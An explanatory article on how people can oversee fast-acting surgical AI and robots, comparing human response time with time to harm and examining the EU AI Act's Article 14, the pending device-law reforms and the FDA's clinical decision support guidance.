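# Human oversight of AI decisions made in seconds during surgery

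## What surgical AI decides, how fast, and how a person can oversee it

Surgical AI is software, sometimes with a machine attached, that interprets data during an operation and either shows the result to the staff or acts on it. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person prevent, correct or stop what the system does, before, during or after it acts. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of most AI medical devices that need outside assessment, and American rules for clinical software depend partly on whether a clinician has time to review the basis of a recommendation. In much of medicine, clinicians have time to check. A radiologist who doubts a computer's reading of a scan, for example, can look again or ask a colleague. Surgical staff may not have that time, because an instrument may reach an artery before anyone has finished reading the screen.

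### Who watches what in the operating room

The surgeon watches the tissue, either directly through an open wound or on a screen fed by an endoscope, a thin camera inside the body. The anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and stable, follows heart rhythm, blood pressure, oxygen level and breathing on monitors, and keeps track of the drugs being given. A scrub nurse stands at the table and passes instruments. A circulating nurse moves about the room, fetching supplies and looking after the equipment. The patient cannot warn the team, and Chinzei (2019) points out in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* that people under anaesthetic cannot react to escape a hazard, which sets surgical robots apart from most other robots that work near people.

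In many robotic operations the surgeon also leaves the table. With the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console, looks into a stereo display and moves two handles, and the robot's arms copy those movements inside the patient (Kazanzides, Fichtinger and colleagues, 2008, *Surgical and Interventional Robotics*). The surgeon gains a close view of a small area but loses sight of most of the rest. Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026), in *The robotic PIANO*, note that immersion in the console can weaken cues from the room. Chinzei, who led the working group behind the first international safety standard for surgical robots, explains that a surgeon concentrating on the endoscope picture cannot watch the arms moving outside the patient's body. The draft standard therefore let an assistant surgeon or a nurse watch the arms instead and react.

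Who could notice a machine error depends on where the error shows. If software labels the wrong duct, the surgeon is best placed to see it. If a robot arm presses on the patient's shoulder, the nurse can see it but the surgeon at the console cannot. If an automatic pump doses on a faulty reading, the anaesthetist has the best chance of catching it, because the reading will not match the other monitors. Some faults do not show anywhere until the machine moves. Marano and colleagues suggest asking of any such set-up "who can recognise, stop, or recover a failure". These may be three different people, who would then also have to tell each other about the failure.

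### What the systems do

The most limited systems only display information. A navigation system, for example, tracks an instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient, once staff have matched the scan to the patient's position on the table (a step called registration). The surgeon makes every movement. Other software advises, for instance by marking anatomy in the endoscope picture, or warns, by predicting an event such as a fall in blood pressure and raising an alarm. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists anatomical recognition and risk warning among the functions that surgical robots increasingly support.

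The remaining systems act, some by adjusting treatment through closed-loop control, in which the device measures the patient, changes a drug dose and measures again without a person approving each change. Others carry out an approved plan. The TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot formerly called ROBODOC, mills bone along a path computed from a scan so that a joint implant will fit. Chinzei describes the surgeon's role as approving the path and then monitoring the cutting.

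A few experimental systems choose their own movements. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, describes an assistant that steered the camera by itself during in vivo trials. With a surgeon of 27 years' experience, it ran without intervention for 90.8% of a 16.2-minute procedure, and people interrupted it only to wipe the lens. With a surgeon of five years' experience, the procedure took 35.4 minutes, people corrected the view four times, and the assistant ran without intervention for 76.6% of the time. Two surgeons are too few to show that experience caused the difference, but the assistant clearly needed more supervision in the second case. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, an August 2026 review, describes AI that operates during robotic surgery as almost entirely preclinical, tested in simulations,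 on tissue outside the body and in a few experiments on live pigs.

### The scale of autonomy

Researchers rate surgical robots from 0 to 5 by how much they do by themselves. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the scale in *Medical robotics*, following the existing one for self-driving cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted it to surgery in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* and applied it to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots, 15 of which were older machines with newly cleared features.

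| Level | Division of work, as Lee and colleagues define it | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon works without robotic equipment | Outside the count |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously; the robot steadies or guides | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon selects a task and supplies the information for it; the robot carries out preprogrammed actions | 4 |
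| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient; the surgeon selects or revises one; the robot carries it out | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot selects the best plan and, once the surgeon approves, can finish without help | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without approval | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. At Levels 2 and 3, the makers control risk by having the surgeon review and decide what the robot will do. Few of the 49 robots use AI in the narrow sense of machine learning. FDA submissions reported it for two of them, and makers advertised it for three more. The count of 49 excludes navigation systems that don't move anything and software that works separately from a robot, so it doesn't measure how many systems display information, advise or warn.

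Researchers assign autonomy levels differently. Yang and colleagues put a robot that only follows the surgeon's hands at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1. Lee and colleagues rate bone milling Level 3, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate it Level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, take a breakdown from an international technical report that helps explain the disagreement. It splits autonomy into generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. In bone milling, the surgeon selects and the robot executes. Lee and colleagues give weight to who selects the plan, while Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a hand or a machine removes the tissue.

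However one counts, a robot's level does not measure how long the surgeon has to react. A surgeon could have ten seconds with a Level 3 robot that mills slowly, but almost no time with a Level 2 robot that cuts fast. Lee and colleagues concede that risk ultimately depends on the procedure.

### Four forms of oversight

A person can approve what the machine will do before it starts. This is the easiest form of oversight because the person doesn't have to keep up with a moving instrument, and it suits any machine that works from a plan. However, the patient may change after the approval. Kazanzides and colleagues observe that scans taken before surgery stay reliable only if the anatomy hardly changes during the procedure, which is rare outside rigid structures such as bone. This partly explains why plan-following robots became established in orthopaedics first.

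People can also set limits in advance. Kazanzides and colleagues say a surgical robot should be only as fast and strong as its task requires, and in most cases no faster or stronger than the physician. Ideally, its reach should also be no larger than necessary, though they admit this is hard to achieve because patients and surgical habits vary so much. These human-set limits take effect as fast as the robot acts, but they don't prevent a wrong cut inside the permitted zone.

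Review after surgery relies on logs and recordings. Gumbs and colleagues want every action, dataset and model to be traceable, so that hospitals can see what a system did and suspend it if its performance declines. This may protect later patients, but it doesn't help the patient whose operation is being reviewed.

That leaves intervention during the act, which is probably what most people picture as oversight. A person can override the system by rejecting or replacing its output, take over by assuming direct control of the task, or stop the system. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, an interview study from July 2026, found that every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present even if a robot performed the surgical actions. Participants also expected the surgeon to step in if necessary.

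*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) distinguishes two ways of deciding when the surgeon should step in. In the first, the person decides, which requires watching the robot continuously and correctly predicting what it will do next. In the second, the robot requests help when its own estimate of uncertainty rises. Wu and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which systems slow down, stop or hand back control as their confidence falls. Requests for help reduce how much the person has to watch, provided the uncertainty estimate is sound. If the robot is wrong but its estimate stays low, it will not request help, and the staff may have stopped watching by then.

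The interviewed patients raised a related worry, that surgeons would rely too heavily on the robot. Over-reliance on automated output is called automation bias, and it includes both following wrong advice and failing to act when the system gives no advice. It can prevent a person from intervening even when there is plenty of time, because a person who trusts the display never begins to respond.

### Response time and time to harm

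Intervention during the act can work only under one condition: response time must be shorter than time to harm. Response time is the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the machine needs to stop. Time to harm runs from the first sign of an error that a person could notice to damage that cannot be undone. Written out:

notice + understand + decide + act + machine stops < time to harm

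For example, an instrument might be 3 mm from an artery when its movement towards the artery is the first visible sign of an error. It would reach the artery in 0.3 seconds at 10 mm per second, or in 3 seconds at 1 mm per second.

Laboratory measurements give a lower limit on how quickly a person can respond. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 press a button as soon as a bull's-eye pattern appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. In a companion experiment that required a choice, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,466 adults from the same pool of volunteers pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for letters that differed in colour, shape or both. The average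 rose to 550 milliseconds.

At 10 mm per second, a person with a simple reaction time of 231 milliseconds would press the button when the instrument was 0.7 mm from the artery, leaving the machine about 0.07 seconds to stop. If the person first has to judge whether the movement is wrong, even if that is as easy as telling a P from an F, the instrument travels 5.5 mm before they press the button and enters the artery well before then. At 1 mm per second, the instrument travels only about half a millimetre while the person makes the same choice, leaving almost two and a half seconds for the machine to stop.

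The real margin is smaller than that. The volunteers sat in a quiet room, knew that a signal would come every second or two, and had nothing else to do, but they still pressed the wrong button in 6.5% of choice trials. The standard deviation of one person's times across trials was typically 162 milliseconds, and choice reactions slowed by 2.8 milliseconds for each year of age. A surgeon has to tell a wrong movement from an unusual but correct one, which is much harder than recognizing a letter.

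People who know a machine well can take longer to decide whether to intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novice, intermediate and experienced supervisors of a robot outside surgery, and found that the timing of their interventions differed with expertise. Novices reacted to obvious cues, such as a robot stuck near a wall. Familiarity with the robot led people to give it more time to solve a problem on its own. Waiting is sensible when a stuck robot loses only a minute, but it could be dangerous when a surgical instrument is 3 mm from an artery.

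The same condition also gives a speed limit. If the distance to the artery is *d* and the full response time is *t*, the instrument must move slower than *d*/*t*. At a distance of 3 mm, the limit is about 5.5 mm per second for a response time of 0.55 seconds, and 1.5 mm per second for a more cautious 2 seconds. Treating contact with the artery as the harm is a little strict, since surgeons can often repair a vessel, but even then the time is short. Surgeons interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* said that bleeding requires a response in a matter of seconds.

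Equipment makers have worked with this comparison for years. The international standard for medical alarms, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), defines a delay between an event in the patient and the moment the alarm system detects it. This delay reduces the time that staff who depend on the alarm have to respond. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2* gives a rationale for the standard's alarm priorities, which ranks problems by how soon they cause injury: within seconds to several minutes, after several to many minutes, or after many minutes to hours. It also accepts that some hazards develop too fast for any operator to respond, however good the alarm, and calls automatic protection highly desirable, if not essential, in equipment with these hazards. Intuitive Surgical (2009), the da Vinci's maker, made a similar distinction in an engineering presentation. When a position sensor stops counting,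 the fault develops within one cycle of the motor controller, so the system must intervene. Faults that develop over several seconds or longer often require human judgement.

Stopping a system in time is useful only if it leads to a safe state, in which the stopped system causes the patient no further harm. Intuitive Surgical specified unpowered motors, applied brakes and a maximum stopping distance for its robot arms, which is right when an instrument is heading towards an artery. But stopping does not always produce a safe state. A heart-lung machine keeps blood moving while the heart cannot, and the alarm rationale lists its failure among the events that can kill within seconds to minutes. Anyone who stops such a system needs another way to do its work, and the time needed to start that alternative counts towards the response time.

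## The European Union's human oversight duty, applied to an operation

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out its human oversight duty in Article 14. The duty covers every high-risk AI system, from software that ranks job applicants to robots that cut bone. The article contains no reference to response time or time to harm. Whether a surgeon must have enough time to step in therefore depends on how courts and assessors read a few general words, above all "effectively".

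The duty will cover most surgical AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) to assess it before sale. Most AI devices need that assessment, and only a narrow group that makers may certify themselves can fall outside the duty.

### What the maker and the hospital each have to do

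The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This could mean while the machine is running, so a robot that can do harm within 0.3 seconds would fail the requirement unless someone could react that quickly. It could also mean the whole time the product is in service, so approving a plan the day before surgery and reviewing the recording afterwards would both count as oversight. The wider reading better fits paragraph 2, which gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks without tying this to any moment. But it weakens the duty, because a maker could point to the approval and the review while providing no oversight during the operation itself.

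Paragraph 2, which may contain the most useful sentence in the article for surgery, extends the duty to reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated version of the law, defines this as use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behaviour, and it counts the conditions of use in the maker's instructions as part of the intended purpose. If the instructions tell the surgeon to watch a robot for two hours without a break, which nobody can do, a lapse of attention is probably foreseeable misuse that the maker has to plan for.

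The same paragraph directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. In a well-made surgical system, the remaining errors will tend to be rare and unexpected, which makes people slow to recognise them.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The level of autonomy is a poor guide to how much time a person has to intervene. The Act has no scale for autonomy, and researchers who use one place the same bone-milling robot at Level 3 or Level 4, neither of which indicates how fast it cuts. Time can therefore be considered only as part of risk or context. An assessor could reasonably decide that a cutter moving at 10 mm per second near an artery needs stronger measures than one moving at 1 mm per second, but the paragraph does not require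 anyone to make that assessment.

The maker (the "provider" in the Act) can build oversight measures into the machine where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital (the "deployer") to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a speed limit near blood vessels, or specify that the hospital have an assistant watch the robot's arms. Since either kind of measure is enough, a maker could apparently build in nothing and write in the manual that a trained surgeon must be ready to stop the robot at any time.

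Two other provisions make that harder. Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, and the Medical Devices Regulation, the EU's main law on devices, both put safe design first, protective measures next, and information and training last. A maker who relied on vigilance alone would have to explain why a safer design was not feasible. The order matters because a hospital cannot change a robot's speed or stopping distance. If these leave too little time to intervene, the hospital can only decide not to use the robot for that operation.

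### Understanding, interpreting and overriding in seconds

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for anomalies. The understanding can come from training weeks earlier, but the monitoring happens during the operation and takes up the first part of the response time. It works only if someone is looking at the right place. When the surgeon sits at a console, nobody can monitor the robot's outer arms unless the hospital assigns a second person to do it.

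The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially with systems that inform or recommend. A maker could plausibly satisfy this item with a paragraph in the manual and a slide in the training course, but awareness of a bias does not remove it. When awareness does help, it takes time, because a surgeon who distrusts a highlighted duct has to check it against the tissue. The surgeon can usually hold the instrument still during the check if the system only displays information, but a machine that acts will keep moving.

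Correctly interpreting the output is another of the five, and the article lists the available interpretation tools as a factor to consider. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read is useful when planning an operation but nearly useless when the instrument will reach an artery in three seconds. Some systems give the surgeon nothing to interpret in advance, because their output is the movement itself.

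The overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This wording suits a decision on a loan, which a bank can cancel the next day. In surgery the options run out one after another:

- The surgeon can decline to use the system only before it starts.
- Disregarding advice takes almost no time, but the surgeon needs some other way of knowing what to do.
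- Overriding works only while the action is unfinished.
- Reversal is often impossible. A surgeon can repair a cut duct but cannot uncut it.

A maker could argue that the word "or" makes any one of these options enough, so a surgeon who was free to refuse the robot before the operation had the required ability. The phrase "in any particular situation" counts against this argument, because the surgeon is in a new situation once cutting has begun, and the earlier freedom to refuse doesn't help then.

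### The stop button

The remaining ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Stopping a factory press is nearly the same as making it safe, but stopping a machine during surgery can be unsafe, as with the heart-lung machine.

The legal difficulty is whether "safe state" describes only the machine or the whole situation, including the patient. If it describes only the machine, a robot with unpowered motors and locked brakes complies, whatever is happening to the patient. The broader reading is probably right, since the article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health. Under that reading, however, a machine that keeps the patient alive may have no safe state to halt in, in which case a stop button alone could not meet the requirement.

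The wording gives makers some flexibility. A "similar procedure" might include a fallback mode, in which the device switches to simpler behaviour when it detects a fault or loses its input. The maker might provide a way to intervene instead of a way to interrupt. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" might also allow a maker to leave out the stop button where pressing it would be more dangerous than leaving the machine on. These are all sensible engineering choices, but a maker who picks one cannot be sure that a notified body will accept it.

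The article also sets no limit on how long a stop may take or how far the machine may travel before it halts. Taking over from the robot could come under "intervene", but the article does not require that a surgeon who has stopped a robot be able to finish the operation by hand, or that the hospital keep the instruments for doing so ready.

A surgeon can have all five abilities and still be unable to prevent harm. Suppose she has trained on the robot, knows about automation bias, has a clear display, was free to operate by hand and has a stop pedal under her foot. None of this helps if the instrument is 3 mm from an artery and moving towards it at 10 mm per second, because she has only 0.3 seconds to react. At 1 mm per second she has 3 seconds, and all of it might help. The only word in the article that clearly distinguishes these two cases is "effectively", and the Act gives no method for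 deciding what is effective.

### Recital 73 and the hospital's duties

Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, addresses the problem more directly. It calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, such as a speed limit or a boundary that the instrument cannot cross. It also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene, such as a function that makes the robot request help when its uncertainty rises. But a recital only guides the interpretation of an article and creates no duty of its own, so a maker who left out such constraints would not break the law for that reason alone.

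Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Authority is important in an operating room because a nurse who sees a robot arm pressing on the patient must be allowed to stop it without first asking the surgeon. In a strongly hierarchical team, that may need a written rule.

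Attention is not on this list. A hospital can assign oversight to a fully trained surgeon with complete authority who is also performing the operation, and whose workload may leave no attention for the machine. The article covers workload at best through the word "support", and it leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff.

The hospital must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the maker and the authorities and suspend use. By following these rules, the hospital could detect a robot that repeatedly stops too late, but only after it has done so with some patients.

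### Why the wording is open

The Act covers many sectors, and one article on oversight has to work for all of them. EU product law also usually sets the goal and leaves the detail to technical standards.

A fixed number of seconds would be wrong for most devices. If the Act guaranteed the overseer two seconds, that would be ample for lifting a foot off a pedal, tight for judging whether a highlighted duct is the right one, and far too short if the alternative to a stopped machine takes a minute to set up. It would be dangerous when a position sensor fails, because the automatic cut-off cannot wait two seconds for a surgeon's veto. Open wording also lets a maker replace human reaction with a built-in limit where the limit protects the patient better. A stricter rule might ban some machines that are safe because they don't depend on anyone's reflexes.

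The main drawback is that two competent assessors can apply Article 14 to the same robot and disagree. There is reason to expect this, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that notified bodies' assessment practices already diverge under the existing device rules. The EU had designated 51 of these bodies under the Medical Devices Regulation by December 2025. Article 14 is also vaguer than many of the requirements they assess now.

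The article's open wording also encourages compliance through paperwork. Training records and warnings in a manual are easier to produce than evidence that surgeons can stop the machine in time, and the article does not clearly require that evidence. If a patient is then injured, the records will show that a trained surgeon with a stop pedal was responsible for oversight, and the surgeon may take the blame for a failure that no human could have prevented.

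When EU lawmakers had a single use in mind, they wrote a requirement that an inspector can check. Under paragraph 5 of the same article, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The American rules for clinical software are also more specific in that they take the clinician's time into account.

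The argument against a universal number of seconds is sound, but it doesn't justify requiring no measurement. The Act could have left the number open and still required each maker to work out the time to harm for its own device, test how fast users respond, and show that the response time is shorter. That would be just as flexible, and a notified body would have test results to check.

### Dates and missing standards

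None of this binds device makers yet. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that EU lawmakers agreed on 7 May 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Older machines may remain exempt for longer. Orrick notes that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which start in December 2027, will apply to systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them later. Article 111 of the Act treats existing high-risk systems in general in much the same way. A hospital that buys a surgical robot in early 2028 could therefore use it for many years without the robot ever having to meet Article 14.

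The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only user assistance, convenience or performance no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health. That exception probably covers most of the AI that matters in an operating room. A self-steering camera, for example, is a convenience, but it could endanger the patient by losing sight of a bleeding vessel.

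Lawmakers postponed the rules largely because the harmonised standards were not ready. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a maker that follows it can presume its product meets the corresponding part of the law. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Taylor Wessing noted after the May agreement that the necessary standards were still not in place. The relevant draft for Article 14 is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It has to serve every sector, so it is unlikely to contain a stopping time for surgical robots.

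The international standards for surgical robots and medical alarms go into more detail, but makers cannot use them to claim compliance with Article 14. That may change because, according to Orrick, the Omnibus requires the Commission to request unified standards that cover both the AI Act and the existing product laws. The standards bodies could use a unified standard for surgical robots to define how quickly a surgeon must be able to stop one.

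The Omnibus also lets the Commission switch off parts of the AI Act where a sector's own law already contains equivalent AI requirements. The Commission would find it hard to use this power against Article 14 at present, because the Medical Devices Regulation has no general requirement that a person be able to oversee, override and stop an AI system. The Regulation does require makers to reduce errors of use and to fit certain monitoring devices with alarms. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt a further act clarifying these rules, the day the high-risk duties begin for devices, so makers could learn very late which duties they have.

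### The proposal to move devices to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, which include medical devices. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission must instead take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B, as part of a wider reform meant to make device regulation simpler and cheaper. Article 14 would then no longer bind the maker of a surgical robot directly, but would become a model for rules that the Commission had yet to write. Those rules could take years to appear, but they could be better than Article 14, since their drafters would have only medical devices to consider and could include response times.

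The hospital's duties would be harder to carry over. For Section B products, the requirements the Commission must take into account are those in the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Article 26 is in the next part, which covers the obligations of makers and users. EU device law deals mainly with manufacturers and leaves much of the regulation of hospitals to national governments. A transfer could therefore preserve the stop button but lose the EU-wide duty to assign a trained person with the authority to use it.

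The European Parliament tried to make the same move through the Omnibus in its March 2026 negotiating position, but the member states refused. In an April 2026 note, the Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the national governments, reported no support for such a "radical change". It warned that the change would largely exempt the sectors concerned from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, and offered Parliament a compromise package instead. Only machinery moved to Section B in the final deal, so the Act now imposes fewer requirements on an AI-controlled robot in a factory than on one in an operating room.

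MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, has argued throughout for the transfer. Olbrechts (2026) makes its case in most detail in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, writing that human oversight and the other safeguards would remain, and that the notified bodies that already assess devices would check these safeguards in their clinical context. A company making AI software for cancer detection already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, and he thinks a separate procedure for the AI would repeat that work without adding any real check for patients.

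The point about context is a good one for surgery, because whether three seconds is enough depends on the instrument, the tissue and the surgeon's other tasks. An assessor who knows surgical devices can judge this better than one who knows only AI. The point about duplication is weaker, because under Article 43 of the Act, makers of Section A products already follow their sector's normal assessment procedure, which includes the AI requirements. They still have to meet two sets of requirements, but the Act does not require two separate certifications for a surgical robot.

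Olbrechts also concedes that the transfer could create a period in which neither set of rules clearly applies. He proposes that the Commission quickly write specific AI requirements into the device regulations, with clear dates. He adds that not all notified bodies have the expertise to assess AI. His claim that oversight would survive the move therefore depends on rules that don't exist yet and on assessors who may still need training. After the May agreement, MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) called the device reform the "critical vehicle" for what the industry had failed to get from the Omnibus.

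Health Action International, a non-profit that works on health policy, took the other side. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns of fragmentation, legal uncertainty and standards that differ between sectors. It adds that uncertainty can delay the use of AI in healthcare, because hospitals and patients need to trust a system before they adopt it. Both groups complain of fragmentation, but MedTech Europe objects to two laws for one device, while Health Action International objects to different levels of protection in different sectors. For a patient under anaesthetic, the number of laws matters less than whether at least one of them requires a workable way to stop the machine. At present only the AI Act contains an explicit general duty of that kind.

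### Where Parliament and the Council stood in December 2026

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, records that several delegations supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices. Some also wanted to strengthen the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements within device law. This suggests that some national governments had softened their stance, but it does not establish a reversal of April's position, because a different Council working group handled the device reform and "several" delegations are not a majority.

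Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the result as largely the Commission's proposal with certain changes. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, criticised the committee for missing a chance to improve patient safety and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks. These accounts suggest that the committee kept some form of the move away from the Act.

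The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December. According to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026), ministers agreed on a compromise drafted by Ireland, then holder of the Council's rotating presidency, and Luxembourg's health ministry expected it to simplify the rules while keeping a high level of health protection. In its *Medizinprodukte* statement the same day, the TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. If that description is right, the Council has also moved towards looser AI rules for devices, eight months after it found no support for the idea.

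The association proposes instead to lower costs by reducing checks on makers with a proven record of quality and safety, while leaving the general requirements unchanged. Its members earn money from inspections and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so both groups have an interest in the outcome. The proposal would work poorly for a new kind of surgical robot, because a maker's good record with older devices shows little about whether a surgeon can stop the new one in time.

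The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a final text with the Council. Unless that text changes the law, Article 14 will apply to new AI medical devices from 2 August 2028.

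## The American rule for software used in time-critical decisions

American regulators explicitly consider how much time a clinician has, which Article 14 does not require, but they do so mainly to decide whether advisory software counts as a medical device. Once it is classified as a device, no general rule requires the maker to show that a surgeon would have time to catch its errors.

### The four criteria

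Congress created the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device. Makers can sell this software without FDA review. To qualify, it must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests blood or other samples, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements, such as a heart monitor.
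2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

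None of the four criteria mentions time, but FDA considers it when applying the fourth. Under the agency's guidance of 29 January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails that criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may argue for a different reading, but it would be arguing with FDA, which enforces the law.

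FDA expects a fairly demanding review. It recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they developed it on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. One of FDA's examples of acceptable software ranks chemotherapy drugs for a doctor who has time to assess the studies behind the ranking. A surgeon could read most of this material weeks before an operation, but she cannot check in advance how the software will apply its method to her patient.

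FDA supports its reading by arguing that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, is stronger when people have to act urgently, because they have no time to consider other information. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, calls this argument controversial. It objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA's only source is an aeronautics paper from 2004.

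One old paper from another field is weak evidence, but FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even an unbiased surgeon couldn't review a recommendation in a fraction of a second. Doctors' experience with urgent decisions shows that they can act under pressure, not that they can check software while doing so.

### No threshold for "time-critical"

FDA gives examples instead of a number of seconds or hours. Three of them contrast software that it would leave alone with a similar product that it would regulate:

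| FDA would leave alone | FDA would regulate | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulation problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Time |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment | Time |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan the operation | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Time and data |

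The software in the left-hand column may give only one recommendation. FDA still regards such software as failing the third criterion, but it has chosen not to enforce the device rules against it where only one option is clinically appropriate.

Only the lung transplant example involves predictions made during an operation. It is also the least helpful for working out what counts as urgent, because it varies the type of data as well as the time available. Software that uses near real-time measurements would probably fail the first criterion however long the clinician had to decide. The heart example isolates time better, since its two products differ only in the 24-hour window.

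Elsewhere in the guidance, FDA treats as time-critical both a stroke alarm, which may leave minutes to respond, and a prediction that a patient with heart failure will need hospital care, which could leave days. The law firm Covington notes that FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical, a question already open in 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear how far ahead software would have to predict to avoid review.

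The 24 hours in the FDA's guidance is the period in which a heart problem may occur, and a doctor might have to respond much sooner to prevent it. Cooley instead takes the guidance to cover recommendations that need a response within, for example, 24 hours.

The lack of a time threshold makes no difference when an instrument is about to reach an artery, because that decision is time-critical under any definition. It could matter for less urgent advice, such as whether to switch from keyhole to open surgery in the next half hour. Without a threshold, nobody has to compare response time with time to harm. The FDA instead infers from the software's purpose that time is short.

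### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the previous version, shows that FDA then discussed urgency mainly under the third criterion. FDA argued that software for time-critical decisions directs clinicians instead of supporting them with recommendations. According to BioWorld, the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson objected that FDA had added a condition not in the statute.

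The CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. According to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026), FDA refused in January 2025 and defended its positions. A year later, it relaxed some of them without first asking for public comment.

The version of 6 January 2026 removed most of the time-critical language from the discussion of the third criterion and moved automation bias to the fourth. It left one time-critical reference under the third criterion, which a commentary in the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. FDA deleted that reference on 29 January. The discussion of the fourth criterion already contained a nearly identical sentence about insufficient time in 2022, although Covington describes the time limit as an addition.

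The move has little practical effect. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that urgent software failing the third criterion was already a device, so also failing the fourth doesn't change its status. FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations doesn't help urgent software either, because it applies only to software that meets the other criteria.

The legal argument may be stronger now, though. Thompson's objection about the third criterion was reasonable, since an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation. The same objection is harder to make about the fourth, because a clinician needs time to review anything.

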